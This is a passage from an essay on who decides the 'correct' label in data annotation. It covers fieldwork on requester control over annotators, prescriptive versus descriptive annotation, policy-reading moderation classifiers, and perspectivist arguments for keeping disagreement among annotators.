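In one of the Sofia projects, annotators labelled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish company, which supplied step-by-step instructions and its own labelling software. They selected the damaged part from a menu, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. Nobody at the annotation firm knew what the labels were for, though its founder guessed that the company wanted an app for insurance claims. Ali, who managed the annotators, had never asked. When they labelled the damage inconsistently,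 he called them into the office for what the founder described as "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

A dent exists regardless of what the requester thinks, but its severity depends on who is judging it. An insurer, a mechanic and a driver making a claim might each grade it differently, but the annotators learned only the requester's scale. They could hardly have questioned that scale without knowing its purpose.

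A large corporation in Buenos Aires wanted to know what kinds of vehicle drove into a petrol station. It had given the same trial job to several labelling firms and planned to sign a contract with the best. Unusually, it supplied no categories. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst began counting vehicles in an hour of camera footage. Some soon lost track, so the group agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and later added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

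The group settled such questions by trying, in the quality analyst's words, "to guess what the client would value the most." The reviewer recalled an earlier project on which she was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she then concluded that she had been wrong all along. Miceli and colleagues think the case shows how deep the requester's authority goes, because the annotators deferred to it even when nobody had told them what to do. In their view, the annotators were asking what the client wanted instead of what the data contained.

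This is good evidence of deference, but it is less clear that anything was lost. The annotators could not tell from the footage whether an SUV is a car, because that depends on what the counts are for, and only the client knew that. The firm was also competing for a contract, and anyone in that position would consider what the customer wanted.

In the other Sofia project, annotators classified faces for a company developing facial recognition for mobile phones. The photographs looked like those on anyone's phone, such as selfies, a couple and a child holding a cat. Annotators drew a box around each face and recorded the person's sex, age group and "ethnicity", for which the emailed instructions gave seven options: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The researchers repeatedly asked how anyone could tell. The question surprised Ali. "Everything is clear!"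 he said, and zoomed in on the skin around someone's eyes to show that the person was over 65. None of the annotators had asked him a question about the project.

Here the requester's categories damaged the data. A person in a photograph has an actual age, even if an annotator guesses it wrongly, but the requester's list had no correct label for a Nigerian's ethnicity. It also had no entry that named people from the Middle East, yet the firm's annotators, almost all of whom came from there, did not object.

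Their silence is hard to interpret. Many annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, and Miceli and colleagues report that some simplified their answers as a result. "Everything is clear" may have meant only that the instructions were easy to follow. The founder called the project one of the firm's most controversial but doubted that clients would spend money on ethical questions. An intern assessing the firm's social impact suspected that clients preferred a supplier that "doesn't ask too many questions". Both were speculating about clients' motives, and the researchers did not interview the company that ordered the labels.

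### Pay, bans and the pressure to comply

The annotators in Sofia seemed to follow the categories willingly, but Miceli and Posada studied people who had much more to fear from disagreeing. Between 2019 and 2021, they collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, mostly with annotators at a firm in Buenos Aires and Venezuelans working through three online platforms. Their title uses the term "dispositif", which the philosopher Michel Foucault used for a network of texts, habits and tools through which power works. Here it includes the instructions, the menus that offer only the requester's labels, and the scores that measure compliance.

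Some of the instructions contained open threats. One document warned that people "providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". The platforms judged quality automatically. They gave annotators the same item twice to see whether the answers matched, inserted items with known answers, and, according to the annotators, compared each person's labels with those of others and treated the most common answer as correct.

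A ban could do annotators serious financial harm. The Venezuelans earned about 20 dollars a week on average, when the country's minimum wage was worth about 1 dollar a month. They could withdraw their earnings only after accumulating 5 to 12 dollars, and they lost the money if they were banned before then. One annotator with diabetes had no other income and paid for her own insulin. Another annotator, Juan, said that a platform had expelled him without explanation despite his high accuracy score, and that asking about it in the platform's chat channel could lead to a ban.

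Some evidence suggests that this pressure affects the labels. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech, believed that his requester would not count a demand to "kick the latinos out" as hateful. He thought a Latino would read it differently, but expected the requester to mark that answer as wrong. Other annotators wrote guides for one another in Spanish, partly because they had trouble with the English instructions and partly to help colleagues match the majority and keep their scores up.

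Those guides undermine the usual measures of quality. If annotators coordinate their answers, a high kappa partly reflects how widely a guide has circulated. The guides also violate the Dawid–Skene model's assumption of independent errors. Twenty people following one guide can all make the same mistake, and the model will count their answers as twenty independent judgments. Some of the agreement may still be genuine, since a good translation helps people understand the task.

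Fear of a ban cannot fully explain annotators' deference. The firm in Buenos Aires paid a regular salary, and its written instructions did not threaten bans. Several annotators were proud to have a desk job. They had organised to win permanent employment and were negotiating for better healthcare. Yet their managers also encouraged them to think about what the client might want, and they mostly did. Poverty may still have played a part, because the firm deliberately hired people with few other prospects.

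Requesters don't clearly benefit from treating annotators harshly, either. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, compared annotators' accounts with those of requesters and industry experts, and identified the pursuit of nearly perfect data as a possible cause of questionable hiring and quality control. On this account, strict control comes more from fear of bad data than from a wish to impose a worldview. The requesters whom Miceli and Posada interviewed all said that platforms were cheaper than outsourcing firms but delivered worse labels. If the platforms' methods contribute to the lower quality, a requester could get better labels by paying for better conditions.

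The evidence on working conditions also has limits. Miceli and Posada found platform workers through Facebook and Discord groups and then through those people's contacts, so their sample may differ from platform workers in general. Venezuela was going through hyperinflation and a pandemic at the time, and conditions may have changed since. Above all, none of these studies compared labels produced under threat with labels produced without threat for the same items. The interviews establish that annotators felt pressure to comply, but not how many labels that pressure changed. Experiments that vary the instructions come closer to measuring such effects.

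### The 2026 review of 346 papers

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, looked for similar problems across the research literature. They started with all 30,897 papers that seven conference series published in various years between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 3,043 with a keyword search, to 489 by reading titles and abstracts, and to 346 by reading the full texts. Three researchers then grouped the findings by theme.

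The review concludes that people manufacture ground truth through a long series of choices, many of them invisible in the finished dataset. Before labelling starts, requesters decide which categories exist and whom to recruit. Annotators who fear losing their pay then suppress their own judgment and guess what the requester wants, which the review calls "performative alignment". Majority voting then discards the remaining minority views.

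The "consensus trap" of the title is the habit of treating the resulting agreement as proof of quality. A requester can raise an agreement score and make the data look better by removing the annotators who disagree. Munir and colleagues recommend paying annotators for their time instead of by the piece, letting them refuse tasks without a penalty, and preserving the spread of their answers. They also show that, of the 346 papers, 252 focus on the Global North and only 35 on the Global South.

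The number 346 makes the evidence for any one claim look stronger than it is. For the claim that the threat of non-payment makes annotators guess what the requester wants, the review cites three papers, including the study by Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan. Wang and Posada also co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent check on their fieldwork. For the claim that volunteers often label specialised data more accurately than paid workers, two of the three papers cited have titles about visual dialogue and model uncertainty. It is safer to check the original study before relying on a particular claim.

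The selection of papers also favours certain fields. More than half of the final set came from CHI and CSCW, two conferences on how people use and work with computers, where researchers often study labour and power. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, supplied more than half of the papers at the start but only 18 at the end, partly because Munir and colleagues applied a stricter keyword filter to it, since many of its papers mention datasets only in passing. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they left out journals and much work published outside the main English-language conferences. They also list the papers that support each theme, but not those that count against it.

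The review describes the whole idea of ground truth as resting on a fallacy, but its conclusion is narrower. It makes its strongest claim, that the correct label is a distribution of people's experiences, only about subjective subjects such as safety, toxicity and identity, which gives no reason to doubt that the snake in ImageNet was a sidewinder.

### Does it matter who chose the label?

The fieldwork shows that requesters can control labels in the way the argument describes, but not how often they do. Miceli and colleagues chose firms with clear hierarchies because decisions would be easier to trace there, and they expected tensions over power to be more visible among vulnerable workers. This was a reasonable way to study hierarchy, but it probably makes hierarchy look more important than it would in a random sample of labelling projects. Radiologists who label scans for a start-up, for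 example, are unlikely to defer to the start-up on how to identify a tumour.

Managers at other firms told Miceli and colleagues that similar layers of control were normal in the industry. The later study extends the evidence to online platforms, but it is not fully independent of the earlier one. Interviewees with the same code names appear in both, and both quote the same remarks by the founder in Sofia.

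A more basic objection is that most of the annotators in the 2020 study considered the labels obvious. If they agreed with the requester, it seems odd to say that the requester imposed anything on them. Miceli and colleagues reply, following Bourdieu, that the categories seemed obvious because the annotators no longer noticed that there were alternatives. This could be true, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because both complaints and a lack of complaints would count as evidence that the requester had imposed its labels. There is also a simpler explanation for labels such as "door" and "tyre", which presumably seemed obvious to the annotators in Sofia because they accurately described the objects shown.

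Harding's point about shared assumptions suggests that a better test would be to show the same categories to people who do not share the assumptions behind them. Miceli and Posada describe a similar case, in which a requester asked annotators to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous". Many of the Latin American annotators said the scheme made no sense to them because it relied on American ideas about race. A similar list had seemed obvious to the annotators in Sofia. The contrast supports the claim that the categories are less natural than they look. The annotators in Sofia had not necessarily absorbed the categories, since people from the Middle East also had little reason to share American ideas about race, and they may have just assumed that the client knew best.

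Miceli and colleagues worry about standards that serve only profit. They do not object to standardisation as such or accuse requesters of bad intentions. Their interviewees said that the work was easier with clear instructions and fewer categories. A Venezuelan annotator told Miceli and Posada that trainers had taught her to "think like a machine". The trainers' reason was that if annotators label police cars as ordinary cars, a self-driving car will learn to treat them that way, which could cause an accident. Given that risk, it is hard to see who would gain from letting each annotator decide.

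The most serious objection is that the origin of a label does not settle whether it is true. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Miceli and Posada report a case in which an e-commerce company wanted software to detect forged identity documents. Workers at the firm in Buenos Aires photographed their own documents and those of relatives, altered some of the pictures, and labelled each "authentic" or "fake". The company had set the task and low-paid workers carried it out, much as the argument describes, but the labels could still be correct because the workers had made the fakes themselves.

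There was reason for concern about how that project treated its workers, and more accurate labels would not have addressed it. The workers were uneasy about handing over their families' documents, and a manager had to reassure them without revealing much about what the client planned. They signed consent forms, but people with few other job prospects may not feel free to refuse.

Defenders of the argument have two good replies. One is that knowing who chose the categories helps in finding mistakes, even if it does not prove there are any. Miceli and Posada found a mail truck category whose examples all came from the United States Postal Service. They also found instructions that told annotators not to label as racist an image the researchers considered clearly antisemitic. Several definitions of hate speech covered only groups protected by American law, which leaves out caste and economic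 class. Someone who knew the requesters were American companies could have guessed where to look for such gaps. Haraway would probably approve of this use of the argument, because it leads to a more accurate account of the world.

The other reply is that some labels can't be checked the way the doctored photograph can. Finding out how someone made a post does not settle whether it is racist. When the answer depends partly on a definition, whoever defines the category also decides what counts as a mistake, and it is fair to ask why that should be the requester. The argument does not establish who should decide instead. Annotators are one possibility, but they are often not the people whom the labels affect. The man in the photograph had no say in whether he was labelled "Caucasian", and he would have had none if the annotators had written the list.

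Miceli and colleagues' main practical proposal is that requesters and labelling firms record whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning produced the categories and who settled the disputes. The proposal is modest, because a requester could do all of this and still keep the final say.

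## The view that those who commission the data may set the answer if they state the rule

Miceli and colleagues propose recording who settled each dispute, but such a record doesn't establish whether the requester was entitled to settle it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) offer a practical defence of letting the requester decide, since some uses of a dataset need one consistent answer. They accept that hate speech has no "single objective truth", so their defence does not depend on the requester being right, only on the requester choosing a rule that suits a purpose and writing it down.

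Proponents of this view want every requester to choose between descriptive annotation, which works like a survey of opinions, and prescriptive annotation, which has annotators apply one stated rule. Neither is better in general. Descriptive annotation suits a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ, while an engineer training a model to enforce a platform's content policy needs prescriptive annotation. If the engineer used descriptive data, the model would learn the annotators' opinions and might remove posts that the policy allows.

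Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets neither apply one rule nor survey annotators' opinions, because nobody chose between the two. One hate speech dataset gave annotators 11 criteria, including whether a tweet "uses a problematic hashtag". Annotators had to decide for themselves which hashtags were problematic, so the labels do not follow one rule, and they are not a proper survey because the instructions did not ask for opinions.

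Prescriptive annotation also makes disagreement easier to interpret. Either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate, and the requester can act on both. In a survey of annotators' views, the same disagreement might simply be the finding. For *LazyReview* (2025), a dataset of careless arguments in scientific peer reviews, annotators working from existing reviewing guidelines reached a kappa of only 0.31 and had little confidence in their answers. The researchers concluded that the guidelines were ambiguous and improved them over several rounds, adding a second set of guidelines and then worked examples.

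A usable rule has to settle more than most definitions do. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022), co-written by a specialist in criminal law, lists five things that a definition of hate speech should address: which groups it covers, whether it protects socially dominant groups, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference counts, and what consequences the speech must threaten. The answers depend on the task. A platform protecting its users may choose a broad definition, while a system that supports law enforcement should flag only what a court could punish. The law also varies by country, so a Belgian system would have to treat language as the basis of a protected group, while a Dutch one would not.

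This defence works for normative questions, such as what a platform should remove, but not for factual ones. Twitter can decide that attacks on journalists do not count as "hate" for its purposes, but if a requester's rule labelled a poisonous mushroom edible, the label would be false.

### An experiment with three sets of instructions

To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. The researchers took the tweets from an older dataset, picking only those on which the original three annotators had split two to one. The majority had chosen "hateful" for half of the tweets.

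| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria in these detailed guidelines? | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does the post meet a short definition (abusive, and aimed at a protected group)? | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines produced high agreement even on tweets that had divided earlier annotators. The short definition did not help, probably because it left people to decide what "abusive" meant. The tweets that divided the control group also did not differ systematically from those that divided the descriptive group, which suggests that people given a vague rule fall back on their own opinions. Only the prescriptive group's prompt included an instruction to disregard personal feelings, but that one sentence is unlikely to explain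 so large a gap in agreement.

The two low scores would probably have been higher on an ordinary sample, since the researchers chose disputed tweets. A written rule does not guarantee a kappa of 0.78. Tonneau and colleagues' trained annotators reached 0.50 using Twitter's policy, although kappa tends to be lower when one category is rare.

The experiment measured only agreement, not whether the labels were right. The published figures imply that each group gave one of the two labels about 80% of the time, whereas the original majority votes had split the tweets evenly. Many tweets must therefore have changed labels, and kappa does not measure whether the new labels were better than the old ones. Röttger and colleagues claim only that guidelines can get annotators to apply a chosen belief, and the experiment supports that.

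### Recording the rule instead of the label

Annotators can give the same answer for different reasons, so agreement does not prove that they followed the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposed guideline-centred annotation, which makes those reasons visible. Annotators see a list of guidelines but not the labels, and they record which guidelines apply to each item. The requester then uses a fixed table to convert the recorded guidelines into labels. Ordinary annotation maps an item x directly to a label, f(x), while the guideline-centred method produces the label r(h(x)), where h is the annotator's choice of guidelines and r is the requester's table.

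For the invented post about journalists, an annotator might record the guideline "dehumanises people because of their occupation". A table based on Twitter's policy would turn that into "offensive", and one based on Liartis and colleagues' broader definition would turn it into "hate speech". If the requester changed the policy, nobody would have to reread the post. Hiding the labels also prevents annotators from picking a label and then looking for a guideline to justify it.

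Ruggeri and colleagues tried the method on 200 sentences from news articles, which annotators had to classify as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. One pair chose labels as usual, and another pair recorded guidelines. The first pair said they increasingly relied on their own criteria and mostly consulted the guidelines for difficult sentences. They may have memorized the guidelines, but there is no way to check this from their labels.

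The second pair chose different guidelines for 115 sentences. They still gave the same label to 66 of these, and for 58 of the 66 they had no guideline in common. An ordinary agreement score would have counted all 66 as agreement. Agreement on labels can therefore hide disagreement about the rule, though a study with only four annotators cannot show how common this is elsewhere. However, recording guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 minutes for labels alone.

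Models can also reach the right label through the wrong rule. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a classifier to match social media comments to guidelines about sexism. It correctly identified 788 sexist comments in the test set but matched 423 of them to the wrong guideline. This may not matter to a platform that only wants to hide sexist comments, but it would matter a great deal if the platform had to tell users which rule they had broken or later decided to permit one of the categories.

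### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, "never actually sees the safety policy" behind them. If the policy changes, the developer must collect new labels and retrain the model. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take a written policy along with the content to classify, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating and enforce it without labelling any examples. AI companies also write standards for their own models' behaviour, but here the developer using the model supplies the rule.

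Such a model has to follow the policy even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, addressed this by training a small model on policies that contradict one another. For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive versions. For some subjects, they also made small changes, such as removing one group from the protected list. The same post therefore appeared in the training data with opposite labels under different policies, so the model had to use the policy rather than just learn what hateful posts usually look like.

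This works only if each policy is clear, so Chakrabarti and colleagues developed a way to find unclear wording. They had one language model paraphrase a policy and another label the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, people reviewed the post and revised the policy. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels matched closely, with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of violations caught. The finished model scored 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, but only 73% on harassment.

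*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that following a changed rule is harder for models than recognising risky content. Song and colleagues paired 265 images with an average of more than seven sets of policies each. A medical policy might allow a photograph showing nudity that a strict family policy would block. Their Policy Shift Score gives a model credit only if it correctly changes its verdict when the policy for the same image changes. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. A small model that Song and colleagues trained on matched pairs of policies scored 72.1. Newer general-purpose models may do better than the ones they tested.

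The labels in this test came from a process much like guideline-centred annotation. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and a program applied each policy to the facts that most of the models had reported. Human reviewers judged a sample without seeing the labels and agreed with about 89% of them.

A rule learned in training can be hard to override. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4, which its developer had trained on a fixed list of harms, scored an F1 of 0.24 on randomly chosen posts when given Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. *LPG* (2026) reports that models that reason freely about a policy also tend to skim it and rely instead on ideas of safety from their training.

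Detailed rules did help the general-purpose models. Adding enforcement details to Bluesky's category descriptions raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged. The best model reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, while Bluesky's own moderation system reached 0.22. Guidelines written for people can also help AI annotators. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), they substantially improved the labels on every dataset tested.

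Developers are still experimenting with how to supply the rule. *AdaGuard* (2026) accepts a list of policies that can change with every request. *Case as Judge* (2026) uses a library of past decisions instead, so a platform changes its policy by editing the library.

The requester can now change the rule these classifiers apply without retraining them, but people still have to decide what counts as applying it correctly. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching experts' decisions. It also tested the public models against a "golden set" of labels, under several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of inputs. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform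 better.

### Objections and replies

No written rule covers every case. Platforms have tried to close the gaps by writing longer policies, and Majumdar and colleagues count about 26,000 words in Meta's moderation policy. Khurana and colleagues note that even courts struggle to interpret hate speech laws consistently. Defenders of the view can reply that a good rule confines disagreement to borderline cases, and that the requester can amend it when annotators find a gap. Classifiers that read the policy make such amendments much easier.

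The reply is fair, but more convincing for some rules than for others. Chakrabarti and colleagues reached high agreement partly by excluding policies that required judgments about a speaker's intentions or the truth of a claim. Platforms often need to make those judgments, for example to tell a threat from a joke.

A long policy can leave so much room for interpretation that it does not determine an answer. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the same 177 rules and asked them to cite the ones they had used. When the models disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules. One classed a crude insult involving Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while the other classed it as merely rude. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and their agreement with each other was low, with a kappa of 0.27.

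A second difficulty is that annotators bring their own views even to questions the guidelines cover. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it. They therefore recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work. Recording the guideline behind each answer would also help a requester spot annotators who follow their own criteria, though an annotator could still choose a guideline for personal reasons. Replacing annotators with a model does not solve the problem, since the model may apply patterns learned in training instead of the guidelines. A requester also cannot simply trust a model's explanation. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may include statements that do not reflect the policy it was given.

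Even a complete and perfectly applied rule may be bad. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that whether a policy's answers are wise is "immaterial" to training their model, which would apply a censor's policy just as it would a support group's. They acknowledge this danger and cite a finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. A government would not make such a law legitimate just by publishing it.

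Röttger and colleagues argue that a visible rule creates accountability, because people can examine and challenge it. This is an advantage over a rule left implicit in thousands of labels. But a platform can ignore its critics, so being able to object does not give people a say in the rule. Röttger and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that those who commission the data may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing the guidelines. Their argument shows that a platform needs some consistent rule, but not that the platform alone should write it.

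Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that cheap classifiers will let small online communities write and enforce their own rules. This would give members more influence, particularly if they could vote on the rules or leave. It would do less for outsiders whom members attack.

In practice, many requesters do not publish their rules. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The guidelines were available for only 34.1% of the tasks, and for 18.7% the papers reported whether annotators had been trained. The true figures may be lower, because the search favoured papers that emphasise human annotation. Some companies also keep their rules private. Facebook moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines that the public saw only after a whistleblower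 shared them in 2021. Bluesky does not disclose its rules for human moderators, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use those of a company that automates some of its labelling.

A platform may have a reason to keep its exact rule secret, since spammers who know it can write posts that just avoid breaking it. That could justify withholding some details from the public while letting independent auditors see them. This reason is weaker for research datasets, whose users need the guidelines to know what the labels mean. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) urges dataset creators to commit to one kind of annotation and release their guidelines, and the method of Ruggeri and colleagues requires publishing them. The view defends only requesters who state the rule, so secrecy is an objection to how requesters behave more than to the view itself.

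## The view that disagreement should be kept because several answers can be valid

Even when a requester publishes a clear rule, each item still gets only one answer. Perspectivists object that many items have more than one good answer. Their position comes mainly from research on language processing. Their claims range from modest advice about collecting labels to a new theory of truth, so objections to one version often don't apply to another.

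### How the position developed

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) based their argument on a medical task. Annotators read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose from a list the relation it expressed between them, such as "treats" or "causes". One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors use in scans, to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some annotators chose "causes" and others chose "side effect". The list defined the two differently, but most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty concluded that the sentence had no single correct label.

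Aroyo and Welty's alternative, "crowd truth", records how many votes each relation receives. One sentence got five votes for "causes", four for "side effect", three for "manifestation", two for "symptom" and one for "associated with". A relation's score is its votes divided by the square root of the sum of all the relations' squared votes. Here that sum is 55, so "causes" scores 5 / √55, or 0.67, and "side effect" scores 0.54. If everyone chooses the same single relation, it scores 1. They gave clear sentences more weight in training and testing, because a system should not lose many points on a sentence that people cannot classify either.

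Aroyo and Welty also doubted that better guidelines would help. The guidelines for one older dataset told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere to escape the chaos in the capital counted as locating her in the capital. They argued that such rules raise agreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to give answers they may not believe. A defender of prescriptive annotation could reply that the geographic rule was simply a bad one.

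*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to how models are tested. People who build translation software have long accepted that a sentence has several good translations, and their scoring methods allow for this. Basile and colleagues think that labelling tasks differ from translation only in degree. They therefore reject testing models only on items where annotators agree. Doing so would raise scores, but only by leaving out the difficult part of the task.

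*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the answers cannot all be right. If three people label an ImageNet photograph of a desk "mouse", "keyboard" and "phone", their answers don't contradict each other. Plank accepts that one label makes sense when people largely agree, as they do about whether a picture contains a bird. It makes less sense when the question is whether someone who answers "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no.

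### Weak and strong perspectivism

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two forms of the view:

- In weak perspectivism, the requester gathers many people's judgments of each item and takes them all into account, but may then reduce them to one label.
- In strong perspectivism, the requester collects several labels for each item and keeps them all when training or testing models.

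One much-discussed item comes from a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence is "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside", and the second is "Advances in electronics come in waves". Of 100 annotators, 82 said that the second follows from the first, 17 said that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one said that the two conflict. They disagreed about how "electronics" relates to "technological advances". The table below shows how each form of perspectivism would treat the item, with two rows for the strong form because a requester can use either soft labels (the shares of annotators choosing each answer) or annotator-level labels.

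| Approach | What the dataset stores | What a model trains on | What counts as correct in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | All 100 judgments, or only the final label | "Follows" | "Follows" |
| Strong, with soft labels | All 100 judgments | 82%, 17% and 1% | The same percentages |
| Strong, with annotator-level labels | All 100 judgments, each linked to its annotator | Each annotator's own answer | Each annotator's own answer |

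Suppose one model gives the three answers probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, while another gives them 80%, 18% and 2%. Both choose "follows", so both are correct on a test with a single gold label. A strong perspectivist could instead use cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose answer k and qₖ is the probability the model gave it. Lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.85 and the second 0.51, because the second model's probabilities are close to the annotators' shares. If the task were to predict each annotator's label, a model that predicted "follows" for everyone would be right 82 times out of 100, and could improve only by predicting which annotators would choose a different answer.

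Researchers use the terms "weak perspectivism" and "strong perspectivism" inconsistently. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, in their survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, limit the weak form to collecting and analysing unmerged labels. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, associates it with the belief that a correct answer exists. Cabitza and colleagues define it broadly enough to include a meeting at which several experts discuss a case and settle on one answer. Tonneau and colleagues' hate speech dataset also seems to qualify under that definition, since three people read each tweet before the majority vote. Someone who thinks that every item has one correct label, or that the requester may set the rule, can accept the weak form in all these senses, so the main dispute is about the strong form.

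### Three reasons for keeping disagreement

Perspectivists often combine the claims that keeping disagreement improves models, represents people fairly and has value in itself. These claims need different kinds of support, and one can be true even if the others are false.

Whether keeping disagreement improves models is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task. In 2022, Plank noted that learning directly from unmerged labels had shown more promise for images than for language. If majority labels produced a better model for some task, that would be a reason to discard the minority's answers.

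Another argument for keeping disagreement is that discarding it is unfair, regardless of how it affects performance. Cabitza and colleagues object that majority voting presents the opinion of the largest group as objective, and that the majority label may not represent any individual well. In one study, 13 radiologists read 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. This is a less convincing case of unfairness than it looks, because a radiologist who misreads a scan has no claim to have the mistake represented. The argument is stronger for questions such as whether a joke degrades people, especially if the people it targets tend to answer differently from everyone else.

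Fair representation also depends on who the annotators are. In the earlier example of joking slurs, hiring three people from group A and two from group B would give each disputed post a soft label of 60% toxic, while hiring two from A and three from B would give 40%. Neither figure measures what the public thinks. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young, and that a few prolific annotators can supply most of a dataset's labels. Recruiting more widely would help, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that it can burden minority groups and threaten their privacy without giving them a better system.

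### Does disagreement have value in itself?

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, make the most ambitious claim. "Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself. They describe a history in which researchers first treated label variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve models, and should now preserve it for its own sake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

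1. Language models increasingly do open-ended work, such as counselling and creative writing, where people want different things.
2. When annotators disagree about what makes a good answer, they often express different values and not mistakes.
3. Merging their labels hides those differences, and widely used models can then influence the decisions and political beliefs of many people.
4. Developers should therefore treat the preservation of variation as a basic design principle, even if it costs more.

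The first three steps give good reasons to preserve disagreement, but those reasons concern how preserving it affects people. The further benefits that Xu and colleagues list, such as more representative models, greater transparency and better research, are also effects. None of these reasons shows that variation would be worth keeping if it did nobody any good.

One way to test the claim is to imagine a dataset that nobody will ever use again. Deleting the 18 minority answers about electronics would change no model or decision, and it is hard to see what would be lost. Deleting people's accounts of what they find degrading might seem worse, but the natural explanation is that it would disrespect those people, which is close to the argument from fairness. If variation itself were valuable, we would also have some reason for regret whenever annotators talked through a dispute and came to agree.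 Xu and colleagues could answer that they want to preserve the differences people have, not create or prolong them, but this again makes the people matter more than the variation.

The claim works better as advice. A developer who keeps disagreement only because it improves test scores will discard it, along with the minority's views, once it no longer improves them. A firm commitment to preserving variation prevents this. Xu and colleagues explain "Selbstzweck" as a guiding design principle, and a principle can be worth following strictly even if its benefits are its only justification.

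### The charge of relativism

Critics may suspect that perspectivists have given up on truth, and Aroyo and Welty give them reason to. They write that, outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative" and has most to do with agreement. If so, the sidewinder in ImageNet would have been a Saharan horned viper for as long as the annotators agreed that it was. The theory is also a poor defence of minorities, because if agreement makes an answer true, a lone dissenter is wrong by definition.

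Aroyo and Welty had annotators label a sentence in which a physician identified "the relationship between" haemophilia and a joint disease, without specifying it. Medical experts marked the sentence as stating that one causes the other, because they knew this to be true, while the crowd annotators did not mark it that way. Aroyo and Welty count the experts' label against them, which makes sense only if some readings of the sentence are better than others by a standard other than agreement.

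Perspectivists do not need relativism. Several labels may be true at once, as with the objects on the desk, and an ambiguous sentence may have one correct label for each of its meanings. Relativism becomes an issue mainly for questions of value, such as whether a joke is offensive. Even there, a requester can keep both answers because the question is unsettled, without holding that both are right. Sirotkina also notes that strong perspectivism does not deny that factual tasks have a ground truth.

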